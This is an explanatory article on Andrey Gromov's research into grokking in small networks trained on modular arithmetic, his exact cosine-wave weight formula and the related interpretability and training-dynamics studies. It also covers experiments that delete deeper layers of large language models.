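# Andrey Gromov on grokking and the deeper layers of language models

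## Who is Andrey Gromov, and what does he want to explain about neural networks?

Andrey Gromov is a theoretical physicist who studies how artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, acquire their abilities. He works at Meta and holds an adjunct post in physics at the University of Maryland. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), he gave an explicit formula for the weights, or internal numbers, of a small network that does clock arithmetic. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted up to about half the layers of some large language models and found that the models still answered test questions nearly as well as before.

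### From quantum matter to neural networks

Gromov began in condensed-matter physics, the study of how large numbers of interacting particles behave together. He worked on materials whose particles interact so strongly that the interactions, rather than the nature of the particles, determine the large-scale properties, according to Brown University's *Brown physics faculty member earns 2022 Sloan Fellowship* (2022). Such interactions can produce fractons, particle-like entities that are very hard to destroy and move only in restricted ways or not at all. Fractons might one day store quantum information, and Gromov developed mathematical techniques for describing them. He also worked on topological phases (states of matter whose defining properties survive local disturbance), liquid crystals and cold atomic gases. The Joint Quantum Institute, a physics centre at Maryland, lists a 2016 *Nature*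 paper of his on making light behave like electrons in a magnetic field.

He held postdoctoral posts at the University of Chicago and at Berkeley, joined the Brown faculty in 2019 and later moved to Maryland. By January 2023 he was listing both Maryland and Meta as affiliations on his papers. After he changed subject, a National Science Foundation award for early-career faculty and the Sloan Fellowship he had won for work on quantum matter helped pay for both the clock-arithmetic paper and the layer-deletion paper.

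At Meta, Gromov has worked in Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), the company's long-standing research lab. His two 2026 papers use a newer name for his affiliation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) lists it as "Meta Superintelligence Labs, FAIR", and *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) lists only Meta Superintelligence Labs.

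Gromov says he is broadly interested in the emergent behaviour of systems with many degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is any quantity that can vary independently, such as the position of one atom in a crystal, and behaviour is emergent when the system as a whole shows it but no single part does. A neural network is such a system, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers in place of atoms. He says he now works entirely on the scientific foundations of AI, particularly language models, and the topics he has named are grokking, scaling laws, abrupt changes in performance and pruning. The ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, has sixteen entries under his name for 2023 to 2025. Some are workshop versions of the same work, but the entries cover topics as varied as how to choose a network's numbers before training starts, how transformers find the shortest path through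 a graph, and whether models deteriorate when they learn from other models' output. He appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, alignment or governance.

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the total, such as squaring it. The results become the next layer's input, and the last layer's output is the network's answer.

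Modular addition is a convenient task for training a network. It is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock, so with p = 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. If p is 97, there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. A researcher puts some of these in a training set and holds back the rest as test data. The network starts with random weights and gives random answers. The loss is a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. Training uses gradient descent, which works out what small change to each weight would lower the loss on the training set, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this thousands of times.

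The test data are informative because they never influence the weights. A network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising each training sum separately, but it will then do no better than guessing on sums it has not seen. If it also gets the held-back sums right, it has generalised. Ordinarily the two kinds of loss fall together for a while, and then the test loss rises as the network starts to fit peculiarities of its training examples. This is called overfitting, and Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* explains that engineers usually stop training when they see it.

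Language models are neural networks that use a design called the transformer. They read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict the next token. Each layer of a transformer is a block with two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP is a small network of the plain kind described above, and it works on each position separately. The models that Gromov and his co-authors cut down had 32 to 80 of these blocks.

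Transformers also have residual connections, which matter a good deal for the deletion experiments. A plain layer replaces its input with something new, whereas a residual layer computes a correction and adds it to its input. If x₀ is the vector (the list of numbers) that enters a three-layer model and f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the corrections that the layers compute, then the result is

x₃ = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂).

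The output is thus a running total to which every layer contributes. Deleting a layer leaves most of the terms in place but also changes the later ones, because each layer's correction depends on the total so far. Without f₁, the last layer receives x₁ instead of x₂, so its own contribution changes. Whether deletion does serious harm therefore depends on how different x₁ and x₂ are, which we can only find out by measuring a real model.

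### The discovery of grokking

In January 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that a neural network can still learn to generalize after overfitting its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on tables of arithmetic, mostly modulo 97. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. The network saw equations of the form a ∘ b = c, in which every number was an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols stood for numbers. Its task was to fill in the blanks of a table, which the paper compares to solving a Sudoku.

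According to Quanta Magazine, the discovery was an accident. The network had memorised its training sums but was failing on the others, as expected, when the team member running it went on holiday and forgot to switch it off. It kept training and eventually became accurate on sums it had not been trained on. The team's leader, Alethea Power, told a conference later that year that they had been lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful." The team called the effect grokking, a word from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein that means understanding something completely.

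The paper's most striking example is division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. The network was almost perfect on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The loss on unseen examples rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. Anyone who followed the usual rule of stopping when this loss rises would have ended the run long before accuracy on those examples improved.

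The delay in that example is about as long as the team could make it. For this run they left out weight decay, a steady pull on all weights towards zero, which they had found to be the most effective aid to generalisation. Less training data also lengthened the delay. On one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the network needed 40 to 50% more steps to generalise for each 1% reduction in training data when only 25 to 30% of the table was available. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On some tables the network never generalised. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training entries, even when given 95% of the table.

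Power and colleagues also made a two-dimensional plot of the output-layer weights from a network trained on modular addition. The weights formed a ring, although nothing in the training data suggested a circle. The network had evidently found some of the problem's structure, but the paper did not establish how it used the ring to compute a sum.

### Why a physicist would start small

Gromov described the general puzzle to an audience of physicists in March 2024, in a talk entitled *Grokking and emergent capabilities in deep learning*. He said that as networks get more data and computing power, much of their performance improves smoothly, along predictable curves, but on certain tasks it suddenly jumps. He called these jumps "both unpredictable and uncontrollable". That was a fair description of what was known about large models, but it is too strong for small ones, since the OpenAI team could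 already make the jump happen earlier or later by changing the weight decay or the size of the training set. Small models are attractive to study because they still show the sudden jump and experimenters can adjust when it happens.

Gromov made this argument in 2023, writing that grokking offers a way to study "many fundamental questions of deep learning in a controlled setting". His list includes how networks learn features (the patterns in the input that their units respond to), what regularisation such as weight decay contributes, how the choice of training data affects the result, and whether people can interpret what a network has learned. He wanted a model "simple enough to be analytically tractable but complex enough to exhibit representation learning", so he replaced the OpenAI transformer with a plain network that had a single hidden layer and found that it still grokked when trained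 by ordinary gradient descent. He tracked its progress with the inverse participation ratio, a quantity from the physics of localisation that indicates whether a wave is concentrated in a few places or spread over many.

Other researchers have described the same way of working. In *Physics of AI*, a talk from his time at Microsoft Research, Bubeck recommends studying deep learning roughly as physicists study nature, using controlled experiments and toy mathematical models without insisting on full mathematical rigour.

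Gromov has used this approach to study scaling laws. A scaling law is a smooth curve in which a language model's test loss falls as a power of the number of weights or the amount of training text. A popular explanation is that the power law comes from the text, because language is full of power laws (the frequencies of words follow one). Researchers can't test this idea on real text, because they can't remove its power laws and leave the rest. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences, which were random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the walks nor the network contained any power law. The loss still followed power laws, which fitted the measurements considerably better than exponential curves did.

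This refutes the claim that power laws in the data are necessary, but leaves open whether they determine how steep the curve is for real language. Part of the result is also less surprising than it sounds. The authors derive that simply counting how often one point follows another already gives a loss inversely proportional to the amount of data, which is a power law. The fall in loss with growing model size has no such simple explanation. The authors also trained on text from progressively cruder language models, down to one that looks only at the previous token, and found that the exponent for model size changed steadily as the text source became cruder.

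The paper with Shigida and Hanin has a more practical aim. The learning rate, the size of each training step, takes a lot of compute to tune on a large model, so engineers would like to tune it on a small one and reuse the value. This did not work for a recent variant of the transformer that keeps its weights and internal vectors at fixed length. Shigida and colleagues measured how closely weights and internal vectors line up during training, found that the usual theory assumed the wrong amount of alignment, and used the measurement to derive new scaling rules. With those rules, the best learning rate stayed the same as models grew wider and deeper, and performance did not suffer.

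None of this gives a formula for a language model with 70 billion weights. For such models, Gromov and his co-authors turned to a cruder experiment, in which they removed layers and measured how performance changed. They open their paper with the question "How is knowledge stored in an LLM's weights?" (LLM stands for large language model). If a model answers questions equally well without a certain layer, they reason, then the knowledge needed for those questions does not depend on that layer's weights. Biologists reason similarly when they disable a gene. The inference holds only for the questions tested, because a layer that makes no difference to them may be essential for something else. Gromov and his co-authors also proposed using deletion to find out whether different kinds of knowledge are stored at different depths.

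The small models may be too small to show anything general about neural networks. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the tasks networks now perform, and that working out one solution might not reveal why networks generalise. Theorists have nonetheless continued to use Gromov's small network. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), a mathematical study of how networks change during training, gives a two-layer network learning modular addition as its main motivation and cites his formula.

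His two best-developed cases raise the questions of what a network has learned when it groks modular addition, and what the deeper layers of a language model do if the model can lose so many of them and still pass a test of knowledge.

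## What exactly does a network learn when it groks modular addition?

A network that groks modular addition learns a set of cosine waves. Each hidden unit turns the two input numbers into cosines, which reinforce one another at the correct sum and mostly cancel at other values. Gromov could write these waves as a formula because his network is about as simple as a nonlinear network can be.

The network takes two numbers, n and m, each between 0 and p − 1. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 marking the number. With p = 5, the number 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two lists together form an input x of length D = 2p. Each of the N hidden units takes a weighted sum of the input and squares it. The output layer has one unit for each possible answer q, and the network's answer is the q with the highest output. In symbols,

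f(x) = W₂(W₁x)² / (DN),

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights in the two layers and the square applies to each hidden unit separately. W₁ has 2Np entries and W₂ has Np, so there are 3Np weights in all.

Because the inputs are one-hot, all but two of the products in each weighted sum are zero. Each hidden unit therefore squares the sum of its weight for n and its weight for m.

### The formula and why it works

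Gromov's solution sets the weights of hidden unit k as follows:

- weight for the first number n: cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
- weight for the second number m: cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
- weight to the answer q: cos(2πkq/p + φ₃)

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the cosine goes through as n runs once round the clock. The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves sideways, and every hidden unit has its own three. The first two are random, and the third must satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

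To see what the network computes, write u for 2πkn/p + φ₁ and v for 2πkm/p + φ₂. Squaring their summed cosines gives

(cos u + cos v)² = 1 + ½cos 2u + ½cos 2v + cos(u + v) + cos(u − v).

The useful term is cos(u + v), because u + v equals 2πk(n + m)/p + φ₁ + φ₂, which depends on n and m only through their sum. Without the squaring, this term would not appear, because each cosine in cos u + cos v depends on only one of the two numbers.

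The output layer then multiplies everything by cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. The difference part of the useful term is

½cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃),

and the phase rule makes the three phases drop out. What remains is ½cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p). At the correct answer n + m − q is either 0 or p, so this wave has its maximum value of ½ in every hidden unit, whatever the frequency. Multiplying out the whole expression gives nine waves per hidden unit. The other eight all keep some combination of φ₁ and φ₂, which is random, so they are positive in some units and negative in others.

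For example, when p = 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2. If we add up cos(2πk(7 − q)/5) for k = 0 to 4, every term is 1 at q = 2, so the total is 5. At q = 1 the terms are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which add up to 0. The other three wrong answers give the same five values, sometimes in a different order, so they also total 0.

Now suppose the network has 500 hidden units, 100 for each value of k. The wanted waves add up to N/2 = 250 at q = 2 and to 0 at the other answers. The unwanted waves add up like the steps of a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so their total is typically about √500 ≈ 22. The correct output is therefore about eleven times as large as the noise. Dividing by DN at the end doesn't change this ratio, because it shrinks all the outputs equally.

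With 2,000 hidden units, the wanted total would be 1,000 and the noise about 45, so the margin would double, but the network would have no new features. For p = 5 there are only two distinct frequencies apart from zero (k = 4 repeats k = 1, and k = 3 repeats k = 2), and for p = 97 there are 48. Once a network has a unit for each, additional units can only repeat the same frequencies with different phases, which improves the cancellation.

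### Does training find the same weights?

Gromov compared the formula with trained networks, because gradient descent might have found a different solution. The networks' weights were periodic, as in the formula, and he could read off the three phases of each hidden unit. The values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ were strongly peaked at zero, whereas they would be spread evenly around the circle if the phases were unrelated. The peak appeared under plain gradient descent and was sharper under AdamW, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight and includes weight decay.

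The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did. The formula draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random and relies on chance for the cancellation, whereas training can adjust them together. The formula's outputs still show faint false peaks where q equals 2n, 2m or n − m, which are absent from the outputs of a network trained by gradient descent. However, the trained networks' waves were less pure than the formula's, with some of each unit's weight spread over other frequencies, although more data and longer training made them purer.

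Later experiments agree with the phase rule. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), the output phase of each unit in a trained two-layer network matches the sum of its input phases. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. They found that each unit had a single frequency and that the units together covered all eleven possible frequencies. Their network uses the same weights for both inputs, so φ₁ = φ₂ and the rule becomes φ₃ = 2φ₁.

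Most networks in practice use something like ReLU instead of squaring. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Gromov found that his cosine weights also work with ReLU if the network is wider, but he had no proof. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves this in the limit of infinite width, and shows that square waves, which jump between two values, work as well as cosines. Gromov and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then swapped in other rules without retraining. With the absolute value, x² or x⁴, it still got every sum right. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is what guessing among 23 answers would give. The network depends on the part of the rule that treats x and −x alike, which is why both squaring and ReLU work. ReLU has such a part because it equals half of x plus half of |x|.

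### Which functions can be learned?

The waves in the first-layer weights can also run over functions of n and m. For n² + m², these weights become cos(2πkn²/p + φ₁) and cos(2πkm²/p + φ₂), and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. The same substitution works for any function f₁(n) + f₂(m). It also works if an invertible function F acts on the sum, with F⁻¹(q) replacing q in the output weights.

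The function (n + m)² does not meet this last condition. A number that has a square root modulo p generally has two, and the formula can use only one, so its accuracy is about 50%. This is a limitation of the formula, since a trained network's outputs showed peaks for both roots.

Gromov had no formula for functions that mix the two inputs in other ways. On n² + m² + nm, trained networks reached about 97% test accuracy, but did not reach 100% unless more than 95% of the table was in the training set. The test loss also stayed well above the training loss, which he took as a sign that the network had not learned all the right features. On n³ + nm² + m, test accuracy never rose above 1%, which is no better than guessing, even with 90% of the table in the training set. He could not predict which functions a given network would learn. Most functions are impossible to learn, because nearly all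 possible p × p tables are random numbers with no pattern.

Networks learned modular multiplication readily, but Gromov could not write down a solution for it. He and three co-authors found one the next year in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024). It uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. This also works on a clock with a prime number of hours. For every prime p there is a number g whose powers run through all the values from 1 to p − 1, and the discrete logarithm of n is the power of g that gives n. With p = 5 and g = 2, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the logarithm of 3 is 3 and the logarithm of 4 is 2. To multiply 3 by 4, we add their logarithms on a clock with p − 1 = 4 hours, which gives 1. The product is therefore 2¹ = 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

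The weights for multiplication are therefore the same cosines, with log n, log m and log q in place of n, m and q, and p − 1 in place of p. Zero has no logarithm, so the formula uses a separate hidden unit for it. When Doshi and colleagues trained a network on multiplication modulo 97 and sorted its weights by the logarithm, they were periodic.

The same paper extends the addition formula to more than two numbers. To add S numbers, each hidden unit raises its total to the power S. This produces many more unwanted waves, and the width needed to make them negligible grows exponentially with S.

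The team could use formulas for products and sums to build a network for any polynomial. A separate small network computes each product, and another adds up the results. They tried this on six polynomials that networks fail to learn by training, such as 2n⁴m + n²m² + 3nm³ modulo 97, and got every entry in each table right. A network assembled from parts like this can therefore represent these functions, so inability to represent them doesn't fully explain why training ordinary networks fails to find the weights.

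Doshi and colleagues conjecture that a standard network will generalise perfectly if the function has the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)), meaning that each input can be transformed separately, then the results added, then the total transformed. They tested this by taking functions of that form and adding a single term that spoils it, using half of each table for training:

| Function modulo 97 | Test accuracy | With a spoiling term | Test accuracy |
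|---|---|---|---|
| (4n + m²)³ | 100% | (4n + m²)³ + nm | 2.27% |
| (2n + 3m)⁴ | 100% | (2n + 3m)⁴ − n² | 3.93% |
| (5n³ + 2m⁴)² | 100% | (5n³ + 2m⁴)² − m | 72.32% |

None of the three outer powers can be inverted modulo 97, so Gromov's formula would fail for these functions, yet training succeeds. The last function in the right-hand column is at 72%, and n² + m² + nm reached 97% in the earlier experiments, so results for functions outside the conjectured form range from failure to near success. The conjecture has not been proved in either direction.

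### How complete is the interpretation?

Gromov wrote that his results establish "complete interpretability" of what the network learns. The claim is fair for his own network, apart from residual noise in the weights. It is less clear how far it applies to other networks trained on the same task.

The best comparison is a study published in the same month, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a trained network. They used a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units in its MLP and trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Its first step is an embedding, a learned list of numbers for each input symbol. They found that the embedding contained sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention and the MLP combined into the sine and cosine of 2πk(n + m)/p. The output for each candidate q was a sum of terms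 cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p), the same wave as in Gromov's formula.

The evidence for this is strong because it includes interventions. The sum of cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with it reduced the test loss. Removing the frequencies the network relied on reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

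The transformer uses the kind of wave that Gromov's formula gives, but it relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), while Gromov's solution uses all of them. With only five, the waves don't cancel exactly at the wrong answers, but their sum only has to be lower there than at the right answer.

Networks also seemed to have more than one way to compute the sum. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. Both placed the numbers around circles, as on a clock face. According to the paper, the standard transformer then added the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The researchers called this the clock algorithm. The other network used what they called the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points to get a point inside the circle.

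Averaging works because pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie towards 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. A network can therefore compute the sum from the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In general, the signal shrinks by a factor of |cos(πk(n − m)/p)|, which depends on how far apart the inputs are.

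The outputs of the constant-attention network showed this dependence. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the clock formula for about 75%. Accuracy rose from 33% with a single circle to 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

Gromov's network avoids this blind spot because each input has its own random phase. Its hidden units add the contributions of the two inputs, as in the pizza algorithm, but two inputs that cancel in one unit do not cancel in another unit of the same frequency. This is no longer true when the two inputs share their weights. Gromov and colleagues proved that when their shared-weight network adds n and m, its outputs have false peaks at 2n and 2m, half as high as the true one. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the false peaks are at 1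 and 3. The network still gives the right answer because the true peak is the highest.

Researchers dispute whether the clock and the pizza are really different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In a network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. The description fitted plain networks and transformers of one to four layers. It is also quite general, and McCracken and colleagues accept that different circuits could carry out the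 procedure.

Most of the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), concluding that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. They examined the clock network that Zhong's team had published and found that the inputs to its hidden units formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks produced the same disc. A network with separate weights for the two inputs, like Gromov's, instead formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). Flattening the torus gives the disc, so the team counts the two as one family.

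I would not treat the matter as settled, some might say, but the geometric evidence is good.

Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the pizza network from the clock network by their outputs and gradients. They used a scale from 0 to 1, on which a low score means that the outputs depend heavily on the distance between the inputs. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. Two networks can both have a disc in the first layer and still differ in this way.

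Researchers have similarly revised their account of multiplication. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that transformers trained on multiplication lacked the few dominant frequencies typical of addition, which suggested a different and messier method. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, as Doshi and colleagues had done for the simpler network. Four frequencies then stood out in a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, and 496 of the 512 MLP units responded mainly to a single frequency, whereas none of the units did in the ordinary order. The pattern appeared in about 80% of training runs with different random starts, so some runs may end in another solution.

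The number of frequencies a network uses remains the least understood part of what it learns. McCracken and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs uses all of them, as Gromov's formula does, but that adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful. They proved that a number proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones by a clear margin, but they do not know why the drop occurs. The learning rule matters too. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with a modified rule spread their reliance over more frequencies than networks trained with the standard rule.

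More is known about how a hidden unit comes to have one frequency. He and colleagues showed that when the initial weights are small, each unit starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow independently. The frequency that starts out strongest and closest to satisfying the phase rule grows fastest and soon dominates the unit. The waves a unit ends up with therefore depend largely on its random initial weights.

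## Why does the right answer appear so suddenly, and does that carry over to larger models?

Accuracy jumps suddenly even though the weights change gradually. In Gromov's small network, the cosine waves begin to form before the network gets unseen sums right, and they keep improving after it gets all of them right. Researchers have proved parts of an explanation, mostly for networks with one hidden layer. The connection to sudden gains in large language models is much weaker.

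### One training run

Gromov trained his network on 49% of the table for addition modulo 97, or about 4,600 of the 9,409 sums. He used plain gradient descent on the squared error, with no weight decay or other regularisation. The network fitted its training sums first, while its loss on the other sums rose. This test loss peaked just before accuracy on those sums began to climb, and then fell. The gradients, which determine how fast the weights move, grew until the peak and slowly shrank afterwards, so the network was changing fastest at about the time its test loss was highest.

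With too little data, the training loss levels off and the test loss never comes down from its peak. Gromov could not determine exactly how small the training fraction can be, because runs near the limit take extremely long. The limit was lower for larger p, and AdamW seemed to need less data than plain gradient descent.

To follow the waves as they formed, he used the inverse participation ratio (IPR). For each hidden unit, one splits the first-layer weights into frequencies, scales the strengths w so that their squares add up to 1, and adds up the fourth powers:

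IPR = Σ |w|⁴

A unit scores 1 if all its strength is in one component, ½ if its strength is split equally between two, and about 0.01 if it is split equally among 97. The average score over all units indicates how periodic the weights are.

Gromov plotted this average for a run with AdamW. It rose slowly from the start, when test accuracy was still near zero, and sped up around the jump in accuracy. It grew fastest after test accuracy had reached 100%. The IPR then levelled off below the value for his formula, so rough waves are evidently enough for perfect accuracy.

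Gromov thought the basic explanation must be banal: at some point, the network can only lower its training loss further by learning the right features. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the network memorises first, when memorising stops lowering the loss, or why the change is so abrupt. His formula can't explain these things either, because it gives only the weights at the end of training, not how they change along the way. He listed the abruptness as an open problem.

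### Why does memorising come first?

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, gave a proof for the same kind of network, with one hidden layer and squaring. Early in training, such a network behaves approximately like a kernel method. It answers new questions by comparing them with the training examples, using a measure of similarity fixed by the initial weights.

One-hot inputs do not reveal the order of the numbers, so the addition table would be just as hard for the network to learn if the numbers' labels were shuffled. A kernel method uses a fixed measure of similarity, which would have to suit all the shuffled tables at once, and that is impossible without a lot of data. Mohamadi and colleagues prove this most fully for a version of the task in which the network classifies a proposed answer as correct or incorrect. Unless a kernel method is trained on at least some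 constant fraction of all possible examples, its expected error is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. It can still fit its training examples perfectly, so we should expect it to overfit.

They also prove that a network can generalise from much less data if it fits the training data and keeps its largest weight small. In the ordinary version of the task, the fraction of the table it needs shrinks as p grows. In their experiments, the network's measure of similarity hardly changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then changed drastically. Changing the scale of the initial weights could remove the delay completely.

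The first half of this account applies to Gromov's run more directly than the second. The guarantee of generalisation requires small weights. Mohamadi and colleagues obtained them by penalising large weights, but Gromov used no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also say in a footnote that gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution when they tried it.

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2025) may reconcile the two. Tian constructed exact solutions for this type of network from the same waves, but with coordinated phases instead of random ones. They need only four or six hidden units per frequency. With six, a network for p = 97 needs 288 units, compared with 9,409 for his construction that memorises the whole table. About 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found with weight decay matched his constructions. Training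 may therefore find Gromov's waves without finding Gromov's exact formula.

### Is regularisation necessary?

Weight decay helped so much in the original OpenAI experiments that some researchers thought grokking required it. Gromov's network grokked without it, but many others fail to. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues trace this failure to the loss function.

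Most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, which turns the outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them, a step called softmax, and penalises a low probability for the right answer. Once a network gets every training sum right, it can lower this loss by scaling up all its outputs by the same factor, without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that the gradients then point largely in this direction, which delays useful learning. Eventually the outputs are so far apart that rounding errors stop useful learning. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 gives 1, so the computed loss on an example can become exactly zero while the network could still learn from it.

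They tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113. Without regularisation, its test accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. It grokked when they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, even though its weights became larger. When they instead removed the part of each gradient that only scales the outputs, it generalised without the long delay. With Gromov's squared error, a network can't keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs, because an output that overshoots its target of 1 increases the loss.

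The delay also depends on how the input numbers are encoded. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the one-hot vectors with random 14-digit binary codes, memorising became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. So modular addition alone doesn't cause grokking.

When weight decay is used, it does affect the course of training. He and colleagues, whose work on competing frequencies came up earlier, trained a ReLU network on 75% of the table modulo 23 with strong weight decay. The network first memorised sums whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 4 and 4 + 3, and then the other training sums. Next, the strongest frequency in each unit kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated training and slowly brought test accuracy towards 100%. Their proofs cover only the competition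 between frequencies in a squaring network with small initial weights, trained on the complete table, which leaves no unseen sums on which grokking could appear.

In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied where weight decay should lead rather than the path training takes. They considered every solution that fits the training data by a clear margin with the smallest possible weights. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and any fixed training fraction, they prove that even the worst of these solutions approaches perfect accuracy on modular addition as the modulus p grows. They also trained networks on addition modulo 97 with the numbers renamed at random. All 30 runs memorised and then generalised, but the random seed for training accounted for about 93% of the variation in when the jump came.

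*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) explains how the waves emerge by starting from statistics of the training examples. Most theories start by splitting the weights into frequencies, which assumes that frequencies matter. The paper identifies which statistics enter the largest terms of the gradient, and derives from those terms why certain frequencies come to dominate. It studies a two-layer network with a trainable embedding, trained with some wrong labels. The same method can be used on other tasks, such as XOR, to predict before training what structure the weights may form.

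### Grokking without a neural network

Gromov observed that random-feature models, which never adjust their features, do not grok modular tasks. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested the converse by adding feature learning to a kernel machine. They fitted the machine to about half of a table, measured which combinations of inputs most affected its outputs, rescaled the inputs accordingly, and fitted it again.

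On tables modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed flat for about eight rounds before accuracy jumped to 100%. During those rounds, the sensitivities moved steadily towards a striped pattern, in which the entry for two numbers depends only on their difference or their sum. When the team rescaled the inputs with a random pattern of this kind from the start, an ordinary kernel machine generalised without learning any features.

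This supports Gromov's view that grokking comes from learning features, but counts against his explanation of what drives that learning. The kernel machine's training loss was zero in every round, so lowering that loss cannot have produced the features.

Grokking can also occur when there is nothing for the model to discover. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear model to imitate another linear model on random inputs. They counted a prediction as correct if its error was below a threshold. Late in training, the training and test losses shrink at the same exponential rate, but the test loss is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − √λ)², where λ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For λ = 0.9, the factor is about 380. The test loss therefore crosses the threshold much later than the training loss, and test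 accuracy rises sharply at that point even though the model doesn't change abruptly.

In modular arithmetic, by contrast, the test loss itself changes direction. Mallinar and colleagues also checked the error on the correct output alone, in case averaging over 61 outputs had hidden steady progress. That error stayed flat and then dropped along with the total loss, both in the kernel machine and in a squaring network like Gromov's.

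### Training on wrong answers

Gromov's group used the IPR to separate memorising from generalising inside one network. In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained a squaring network with 500 hidden units on half the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation, the network reproduced nearly all its training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly all the unseen sums right.

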